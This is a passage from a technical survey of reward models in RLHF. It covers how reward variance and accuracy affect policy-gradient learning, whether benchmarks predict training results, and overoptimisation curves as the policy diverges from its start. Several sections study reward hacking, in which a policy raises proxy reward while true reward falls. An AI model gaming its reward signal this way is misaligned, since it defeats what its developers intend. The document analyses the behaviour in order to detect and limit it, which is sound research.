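For a numerical case, take a single prompt with $V_0=0$, $\delta=0.5$, $r^*(y^+)=1$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)=1\%$, so that $\rho=0.75$. With $T$ equal to one million, the perfectly accurate model needs at least 442,000 units of time. The inaccurate one needs about 113, if its other scores are close to zero and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many answers. (The general bound guarantees only 101,000.)

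The inaccurate model still improves the policy because it is right about the one answer that training makes common. If it had ranked a bad answer highest, the policy would have got worse just as quickly. Accuracy over all pairs hardly reflects this difference, because it weights comparisons between answers nobody will ever see the same as comparisons involving the top-ranked answer. The full theorem covers nearly every combination of accuracies, so at almost any accuracy some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning.

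The accurate model's scores are only compressed, so multiplying them by a million would repair it. The inaccurate model is guaranteed to produce fast learning only if the KL penalty is very weak. If the rarest answer has a probability of $10^{-30}$, the proof in this example requires a KL coefficient below one ten-millionth, while the experiments described below used 0.05.

### Two reward models that swap places

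The second theorem uses two equally good answers, each with a true reward of 1. For example, answer A might explain why the sky is blue by comparing light to waves on a pond, while answer B tells a story about a sunbeam. Reward model A gives answer A a score of 1 and everything else −1. Reward model B does the same for answer B.

One initial policy writes answer A 10% of the time and answer B once in a million samples. Another policy has these probabilities reversed. Both start with the same expected true reward.

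| | Policy that often writes A | Policy that often writes B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A: variance | 0.36 | 0.000004 |
| Reward model A: time until A has a probability of 75% | about 9 | about 500,000 |
| Reward model B: variance | 0.000004 | 0.36 |
| Reward model B: time until B has a probability of 75% | about 500,000 | about 9 |

These times again assume exact gradients, no KL penalty and a thin spread of the remaining probability. A benchmark that ignores the policy gives each reward model one fixed score, so it cannot rank the two correctly for both policies. Razin and colleagues prove the general result for whole families of policies, where the gap between the two training times can be arbitrarily large.

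Both theorems show what can happen with reward models constructed for the proof, not how often the choice between real reward models depends on the policy. They also assume separate logits and exact gradients.

### Best-of-N needs only the ranking

With best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the candidate with the highest proxy reward among the $N$ also has the highest true reward. The compressed model from the first theorem is therefore optimal here.

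The inaccurate model fails badly here. If $y^+$ has a probability of 1%, a batch of 16 candidates contains it 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, the reversed ranking selects the worst of the 16. Policy gradient succeeds with the same scores because it applies many small updates, and each one makes $y^+$ a little more common in the next batch.

The guarantee for best-of-N applies only to reward models that rank outputs perfectly. For an imperfect reward model, the policy still affects which errors matter, because it generates the candidates.

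### The Pythia experiment

To test the first theorem, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small research language model, on 10,000 demonstrations. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward model and relabelled the UltraFeedback chat comparisons with its scores. They trained reward models on 80% of the prompts and used the rest for reinforcement learning.

Five reward models were trained on comparisons that differed only in the share of prompts with on-policy answers, which came from the initial policy: 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The remaining prompts kept UltraFeedback's off-policy answers, which came from other language models. A sixth reward model was the gold one with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the reinforcement-learning prompts, which leaves every ranking of answers to the same prompt correct.

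| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, half the prompts compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was then trained with RLOO for six epochs, three times with each reward model. The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned proxies raised the gold score more than training on the gold score itself.

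The early lead of policies trained with the proxies did not last, because their true reward levelled off sooner and in some runs fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy. High reward variance is therefore an advantage only in short runs, though Razin and colleagues note that developers often stop training after a few epochs.

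After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.507 with off-policy accuracy and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. The best predictor, at 0.940, was the plain average of reward variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both on-policy and off-policy pairs.

### Can the experiment separate variance from accuracy?

With only six reward models, a standard 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.834 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98, and the interval around −0.507 includes zero. The average of variance and accuracy also weights the two equally without a theoretical reason.

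A more serious problem is that changing the training pairs changed variance and on-policy accuracy together. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes apart the scores of the answers in each pair, so training on the policy's own answers both spreads out their scores and improves their ranking. Across the five trained models, the correlation between variance and on-policy accuracy is 0.999, calculated from the figures in the table. The results from these five models therefore can't show which of the two made learning faster. Of the models included in the correlations, only the sixth, which was built to have low variance, separates the two.

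That model resembles the gold reward applied to only half of the prompts. Its variance is practically zero on the compressed prompts, so its average of 0.111 implies about 0.22 on the others, close to the gold model's 0.256. Slow progress is therefore unsurprising, but it does confirm that accuracy alone is not enough. Razin and colleagues report similar trends with other shares of compressed prompts and other scaling factors.

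The gold reward model makes a better test, because nobody altered it to reduce its variance. Its reward variance is low because of how Razin and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale. They divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over all sampled answers to all prompts, which makes the total variance 1. The reward variance is then roughly the share of the total that comes from differences between answers to the *same* prompt. For the gold model, about three quarters of the variation is between prompts. RLOO's baseline removes that part, so the policy can't learn from it.

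The scaling also affects the proxy's own gain, which had a correlation of 0.982 with reward variance. If two runs change the policy equally, the one with more widely spread scores will usually show the larger gain in proxy reward, so part of this correlation comes from how the gain is measured. The gain in true reward doesn't have this problem, because every run is scored on the same gold scale.

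Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment in four variations with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B. The correlations with the gain in true reward after one epoch were as follows:

| Setting | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of rewards | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
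| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback answers | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

Variance alone was a much weaker predictor in all four variations. The average of variance and accuracy predicted well in three of them. In the fourth, fine-tuning on UltraFeedback made the policy's answers resemble the off-policy ones, so all five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, which differed too little to predict much. The "different scaling" row shows results after dividing each reward model's scores by their typical spread within a prompt, which gives every model the same average variance at the start of training. Any remaining differences in speed must have another cause, such as how unevenly the variance is distributed over prompts.

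### Public reward models on six policies

For the second theorem, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models with very different scores on RewardBench. They trained six initial policies for two epochs with each and recorded these gains in true reward:

| Initial policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (RewardBench 90.9) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
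| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance on every policy, and training with it always increased the proxy reward the most. It was also the least accurate on-policy, and it never produced the largest gain in true reward. On the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, training with RM-Gemma-2B increased its proxy reward by 0.898, compared with 0.484 for GRM-Llama, but the true reward rose about equally with both.

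The clearest change in ranking is between RM-Tulu and GRM-Llama on the two 1-billion-parameter Llama policies. RM-Tulu was the best of the four reward models on the fine-tuned policy and the worst on the Instruct policy. RM-Tulu and GRM-Llama had nearly the same on-policy accuracy on each policy, and the one with the higher variance did better both times, which fits the theory. On the fine-tuned policy, the variance was 0.600 for RM-Tulu and 0.562 for GRM-Llama. On the Instruct policy, it was 0.299 for RM-Tulu and 0.323 for GRM-Llama.

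Other results do not fit this pattern. On Pythia-1B, the two GRM models had the same on-policy accuracy, 70.0%, but GRM-Gemma produced the larger gain despite having much lower variance. On Pythia-2.8B, RM-Tulu had slightly higher variance and accuracy than GRM-Llama but still did worse.

Some of the gaps between reward models are no larger than the variation between runs, especially on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When Razin and colleagues replaced RLOO with GRPO, RM-Tulu lost its lead on the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, where all four reward models came out between 0.274 and 0.290. The ranking of reward models varies with the policy, but it can also vary with the algorithm, and reward variance and accuracy together explain only part of the ranking.

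### Where to measure accuracy

On-policy pairs are usually harder to rank than benchmark pairs, because one model wrote both answers and they tend to be similar. Training a reward model to do well on one kind of pair can make it worse on the other. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, replacing all the off-policy training pairs with on-policy ones raised on-policy accuracy from 58.7% to 66.0% and lowered off-policy accuracy from 76.2% to 63.0%. Reward models that were accurate off-policy but not on-policy gave poor results and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy raises the proxy reward without improving the true reward.

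This suggests testing a reward model on the policy's own outputs, but an independent study found less benefit from doing so. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different share of the preference labels flipped at random. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the study compared the gold reward gained by optimising the proxy with the gain from optimising the gold model directly.

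Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. When Wen and colleagues instead measured accuracy on answers written by the policy itself, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose only slightly, to 0.65, for PPO.

The difference may come from how the reward models were made. Random label flips damage a reward model in much the same way on every kind of answer, so it matters little which answers are used to measure the damage. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models on different kinds of answers, so each was good at judging a different kind. Their setup is more realistic, because public reward models also differ in their training data.

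Flipping more labels should also lower the variance. If people agree on every pair and an experimenter flips 10% of the labels, the best-fitting score gap is $\log 9\approx2.2$, but it falls to 0.85 if 30% are flipped. The less accurate models in this study therefore probably had less variance too, which may partly explain the correlation between accuracy and outcome.

Wen and colleagues found that the quality of the test answers mattered more than their source. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred answer came from near the top of the gold ranking and the rejected one from the middle. For best-of-N, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. They suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so it depends more on how well the reward model ranks very good answers. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67.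 Expected calibration error hardly predicted the outcome.

They also asked what accuracy would imply if the proxy were simply the true reward plus independent noise, both with Gaussian distributions. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings $d$ points of true reward on average, where $d$ is the true reward's share of the proxy's variance. Wen and colleagues computed the relation numerically, but it has a closed form:

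$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt d}{180^\circ}.$$

At 66% accuracy $d$ is 0.23, at 75% it is 0.5 and at 90% it is 0.9. In this idealised case, accuracy predicts the result of optimisation exactly. In the best-of-N runs, however, pairs of proxy and gold models with similar accuracy behaved very differently. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as $N$ grew, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy. Unlike random noise, errors that depend on the answer can concentrate on the answers that score highest.

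### What benchmark scores predict

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report stronger evidence against choosing reward models by accuracy. They trained T5 language models to answer factual questions, using PPO and reward models saved at many stages of training. For each of relevance, factuality and completeness, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model rather than the most accurate one.

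This is weak evidence for a general rule. Chen and colleagues judged the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies of 70% to 78% were barely above those of the best reward models tested. When many reward models are moderately accurate and only one is the most accurate, the best policy will often come from a moderately accurate one by chance alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting, but did not test this separately. The reward models that produced the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality, so variance does not explain all three results. They also caution that they used one dataset, small policies and a single reward model architecture.

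*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models more directly, using human judgement. It ran the full training process with several reward models and put the resulting language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. Among the top reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that did worse with voters. Because this negative correlation comes from a narrow group at the top, it is weak evidence about the difference between good and bad reward models, but it does make a leaderboard a poor guide for choosing among the leaders. Frick and colleagues built their own benchmark partly from sets of 32 answers that one language model wrote to the same prompt, which is closer to what a reward model has to rank during RLHF.

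Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark is a harder successor to RewardBench in which the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

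Malik and colleagues then trained the same policy with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But among reward models built from the same family as the policy, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same performance. The policy started at 54.1 and ended close to 60.3, the score of a DPO model trained on the same preference data. These figures use the best checkpoint of each run, so they would not show a later decline.

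Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. They were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu line, which starts from the same pretrained Llama model and differs only in post-training. Weakening the KL penalty did not remove the gap. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

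In the best-of-16 test, Malik and colleagues drew the candidates from the same policy that PPO started from, and benchmark scores still predicted the results. So the mismatched reward models could apparently rank the initial policy's answers well enough. The problem must be something that best-of-16 does not test, such as the spacing of the scores or the ranking of answers that become common only during training. Malik and colleagues did not measure reward variance, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than use the finished reward model.

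Newer benchmarks are designed to predict training results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate considerably more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations, which look for a reward model's failures, predict training results better than its average performance does. This makes sense if training tends to lead the policy to those failures.

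### Which errors do harm

If accuracy predicts poorly because it counts all errors equally, a better measure would count only the harmful ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on policy gradient training. Its theory assumes that each answer has a fixed list of features, that the answer's logit is a weighted sum of those features, and that gradients are exact.

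A wrong score below the policy's current average usually does no harm, because the answer has a negative advantage and loses probability anyway. If the average is 0.2, a bad explanation of the sky loses probability whether it scores −0.5 or −0.9. The exceptions are excellent answers that the reward model scores too low, and bad answers whose features closely resemble those of high-scoring ones.

Errors on very rare answers are also harmless at first. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ by at most $\Delta$, and only on a set of answers $\mathcal Z$. Shang and colleagues prove that training on either reward gives nearly the same policy up to time $T$, within a total variation distance of $\epsilon$, as long as

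$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal Z)\;\le\;\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. This guarantee expires quickly. With $B=\Delta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, it tolerates errors on answers with a total probability of about one in a million for $T=1$, and four in a hundred billion for $T=2$. Some time limit is necessary, because a rare answer with a mistaken high score, like the one with six everyday comparisons, can eventually take over.

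Some reward model errors even help. In the earlier example, the best answer scores 1 and has a probability of 0.2, while a slightly worse one scores 0.9 and has a probability of 0.6. With correct scores, the worse answer's logit rises almost twice as fast as the best answer's, and the policy gets stuck on the worse answer. If the reward model wrongly scores that answer 0, its logit falls at a rate of 0.12 and the best answer's rises at 0.16, three times as fast as before. This error makes the ranking less accurate, but the policy now moves directly toward the best answer.

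Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out rare enough. If its initial probability is $p$, escaping the mediocre answer takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$, while the policy trained on the wrong score needs at most order $1/p$. The gap grows slowly as $p$ shrinks. When $p$ is one in a million, the two expressions are 2.9 million and 1 million, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that no two answers share features. If the mediocre and best answers have much in common, learning one may help the policy learn the other, and the wrong score may then save no time.

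By the same reasoning, a reward model can cause harm by scoring a bad answer above the average, even if it scores the best answer higher. If the bad answer starts out more common than the best one, the policy can get stuck on it for a long time. A check for reward hacking would miss this error.

Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, the half-point reward sometimes taught it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. With other pairs of constraints, the half-point reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Withholding credit for partial success helps only if the policy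 already succeeds fully on occasion.

To test the theory, Shang and colleagues defined a *harm-aware* accuracy, which ignores a ranking error if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average proxy reward. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the gold model. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were negative in some settings. Giving less weight to answers the policy was unlikely to write did not consistently help.

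Harm-aware accuracy depends on the policy only through the policy's average score, and it still compares answers from an existing dataset. Shang and colleagues also computed it only for the initial policy, so it gives no information about how the reward model scores the answers that become common during training.

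## How true reward rises and falls as the policy moves away from its start

Reward variance and accuracy, measured on the initial policy, describe only the start of training. Researchers have to track the true reward as the policy changes to find out when optimisation stops helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to do this systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later work on overoptimisation uses their set-up.

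Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on demonstrations. They labelled 100,000 pairs of its answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest as a test set. They optimised the policy against each proxy, both with best-of-N and with PPO. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

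With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. On single prompts, the scores changed less smoothly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

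### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the initial policy as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted a different curve to the gold score for each method. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for the two methods, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives its peak:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
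|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ |
| Slope | $\alpha-2\beta d$ | $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum best-of-N score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

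Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-N. The gold score peaks at $d=2$, which is 4 nats or about 147 samples, with a gain of 1. The gain returns to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36, and the gain returns to zero at 55 nats.

The reinforcement learning peak is harder to forecast than the best-of-N peak because its formula has $\beta$ in an exponent. If $\beta$ is 10% smaller than estimated, the best-of-N peak in this example moves from 4.0 to 4.9 nats, but the reinforcement learning peak moves from 7.4 to 11.5 nats.

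The best-of-N formula also has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data on up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and the formula then correctly predicted the gold score on up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, but it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Neither formula described the proxy scores well.

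### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. The coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, except that in reinforcement learning a single $\alpha$ fitted every reward model size.

Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to best-of-N optimization, whether that loss came from a larger model or more data.

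A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than a smaller policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This comparison involved only two policies.

The gold score rose and fell far more slowly with KL under PPO than under best-of-N. The KL of best-of-N grows with $\log N$, while PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. KL includes every change to the policy, even those that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO eventually reached a higher gold score.

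Monteiro Paes and colleagues confirmed the difference in 2026 by estimating the highest reward that any policy could reach at each KL. On summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-N with up to 10,000 samples came close to this limit. PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings. Developers therefore can't use a KL that proved safe with best-of-N to decide where to stop a PPO run.

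Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the gold score at a given KL stayed the same. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending the run early would have done. It also raised the *proxy* score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

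The reinforcement learning formula also predicts a benefit from retraining the reward model along the way. Suppose a developer divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta\,d\log k.$$

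In the numerical example, four stages would add 1.9 to the peak gain of 1.36. Gao and colleagues did not test this. The formula must fail for large $k$, because it implies that gains grow without limit as stages get shorter.

### Why the true reward turns

As the tilt gets stronger, the policy's average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and proxy rewards under that policy. It therefore peaks where this covariance reaches zero, and falls once answers with higher proxy scores are on average worse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive a similar condition for best-of-N, which amounts to zero covariance between the true reward and the logarithm of the proxy score's quantile.

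The explanations of the sky show how the covariance can change sign. Suppose again that the true reward of an explanation with $k$ everyday comparisons is $2k-k^2/2$, which is highest at $k=2$, and that the reward model gives one point per comparison. For simplicity, treat $k$ as a continuous quantity that has a Gaussian distribution under the initial policy, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Tilting shifts the mean by some amount $\Delta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence is then $2\Delta^2$, so $\Delta=d/\sqrt2$, and the true reward rises by

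$$\Delta-\tfrac12\Delta^2 = 0.71\,d-0.25\,d^2 .$$

This is exactly the best-of-N curve of Gao and colleagues.

| Average number of comparisons | KL (nats) | Covariance of true and proxy reward | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | −0.25 | 2 | 0 |

The reward model is right about most of the initial policy's answers, because more comparisons do improve those answers. It makes errors when it applies the same rule to answers with three or more comparisons.

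The same form holds near the start for almost any pair of rewards. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, expand both the true reward and the KL divergence in powers of the tilt. Eliminating the tilt leaves a gain of $Ad+Bd^2$, plus terms of order $d^3$. If $z$ is the proxy reward in standard deviations from its mean, and $j$ is the true reward minus its mean,

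$$A=\sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}[jz],\qquad B=\mathbb{E}[jz^2]-\tfrac23\,\mathbb{E}[jz]\,\mathbb{E}[z^3],$$

with all averages taken over the initial policy's answers. $A$ depends on how well the two rewards correlate. $B$ tends to be negative when answers with extreme scores, high or low, are worse than average. Two reward models can therefore correlate equally well with the true reward and still lead to different curves.

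Choi and colleagues tested this prediction on collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They usually took one rater's scores as the proxy and the average of the others' scores as the true reward. They estimated $A$ and $B$ on 30% of the items and predicted the gain from reweighting the other 70%. Using both coefficients gave smaller errors than using $A$ alone. However, the reweighting went no further than a KL of 0.10 nats, and even picking the better of two samples reaches 0.19, so the test supports the start of the curve but doesn't reach a peak. When they trained a model with DPO, the gain was about half of what the tilted policy would achieve at the same KL.

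### Noise and systematic error

Some of the gap between proxy and true reward comes from chance, because the highest-scoring of many answers is likely to be one whose score is too high. In the earlier case of independent Gaussian noise, true reward lags behind the proxy for this reason but never falls.

If a reward model's errors are independent of the true reward, best-of-N and tilting can't push the average true reward below its starting value, whatever distribution the errors have. Both methods give more weight to answers with higher scores. For any fixed error, a higher true reward means a higher score and so at least as much weight. The weight and the true reward therefore can't be negatively correlated. If the average true reward does fall below its starting value, the errors must depend on how good the answer is.

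A fall in true reward that stops at the starting value is harder to interpret. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses best-of-N when the score is a bounded true reward plus independent error. With Gaussian errors, the true reward keeps rising towards its maximum as N grows. With Laplace errors, which become exponentially rarer as they get larger, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it can rise at first but eventually returns to its initial average, because an extreme score then almost always reflects an extreme error.

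If a reward model's errors vary more for bad answers than for good ones, picking the highest-scoring answer can be worse than picking at random, even when the errors are Gaussian. This is because the highest scores then mostly belong to bad answers with large errors. In one such simulation, best-of-N failed even though the reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward in their experiment to systematic errors on unfamiliar outputs. They give the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, then applies this to answers of any length. They infer that the errors are systematic because Gaussian noise cannot make true reward fall. However, heavy-tailed noise could also cause a fall, and their results do not rule it out.

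### Does the fall always come?

True reward does not always peak and then fall when the reward model is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, so its scores are wrong but it ranks all answers correctly.

In best-of-N, how true reward changes with $N$ depends on $Q(u)$, the average true reward of answers at quantile $u$ of the proxy scores. Gui and colleagues prove that true reward has no more turning points as $N$ grows than $Q$ has. True reward can fall only if $Q$ falls somewhere, and in practice $Q$ usually falls among the very highest scores. With 64 samples, the chosen answer comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time.

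Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim, that under best-of-N any bounded true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. A counterexample is a true reward of 0 for the lower half of the scores, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 up to the 99.99th and 1 above that. The average true reward is then 0.49 for one sample, 0.90 for 10, 0.10 for 1,000 and almost 1 for 100,000. Their claim holds if $Q$ itself changes direction at most once. Otherwise, a developer who stops at the first peak may miss a higher one, and a curve that is still rising may later fall.

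Khalaf and colleagues used a small language model as the policy and trained proxy reward models with only 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell.

Gui and colleagues found far fewer falls in true reward with full-sized public reward models. They judged answers by correctness in mathematics, science, code and instruction following. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate mathematics test with 256 answers per problem, none of four reward models produced a clear decline when given both question and answer. When given only the answer, one did, with correctness peaking at four samples and falling 6 percentage points by 256. Adding a placeholder for the question removed most of this decline, so the unfamiliar input format probably caused more of it than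 the missing question did.

These results limit how far the 2022 curves generalise, but they don't refute them. The 65 combinations had only 32 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a divergence of 2.5 nats from the starting policy. Using 256 answers corresponds to 4.5 nats, while Gao and colleagues went to 10. Many of the 2022 reward models were also tiny by current standards, and whether an answer is correct is better defined than whether people like it.

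### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

Although Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, they found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget $K$, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

In their model, the true rewards of a large pool of possible answers are drawn independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. Someone chooses $M$ pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt. A policy then sees the labels and the prompt and picks a suitable answer. The initial policy picks without any information about rewards, so its expected reward is the mean of that Gaussian.

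Two separate arguments limit the gain. The KL budget allows at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, by the bound for Gaussian rewards given earlier.

The limit from the data starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Any gain has to come from answers that labellers compared and that suit the prompt, of which there are at most $2pM$ on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best one exceeds the mean, or zero if none does. An exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so for any $t>0$

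$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]\;\le\;1+2pM\exp\!\big(\tfrac12\sigma^2t^2\big).$$

Multiplying the 1 on the right by the same exponential only loosens the bound. Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ then gives $\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Both limits hold at once, so

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

To show that a policy can get close to this bound, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. The policy then picks the best suitable answer. The gain has the same form, with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$. For large $M$, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$. Random labelling errors change the constants but not the form.

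With 100,000 comparisons and $p=1\%$, the data limit the gain to 3.9 standard deviations, and a KL budget above 7.6 nats cannot raise it further. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.5.

The practical rule is to increase $K$ in proportion to $\log M$. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so this rule can't be used to set a KL budget from scratch, but it can be used to adjust one that already works. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can grow by about 2.3 nats according to the upper bound, or about 1.2 according to the construction. For best-of-N, this means multiplying $N$ by roughly 3 to 10.

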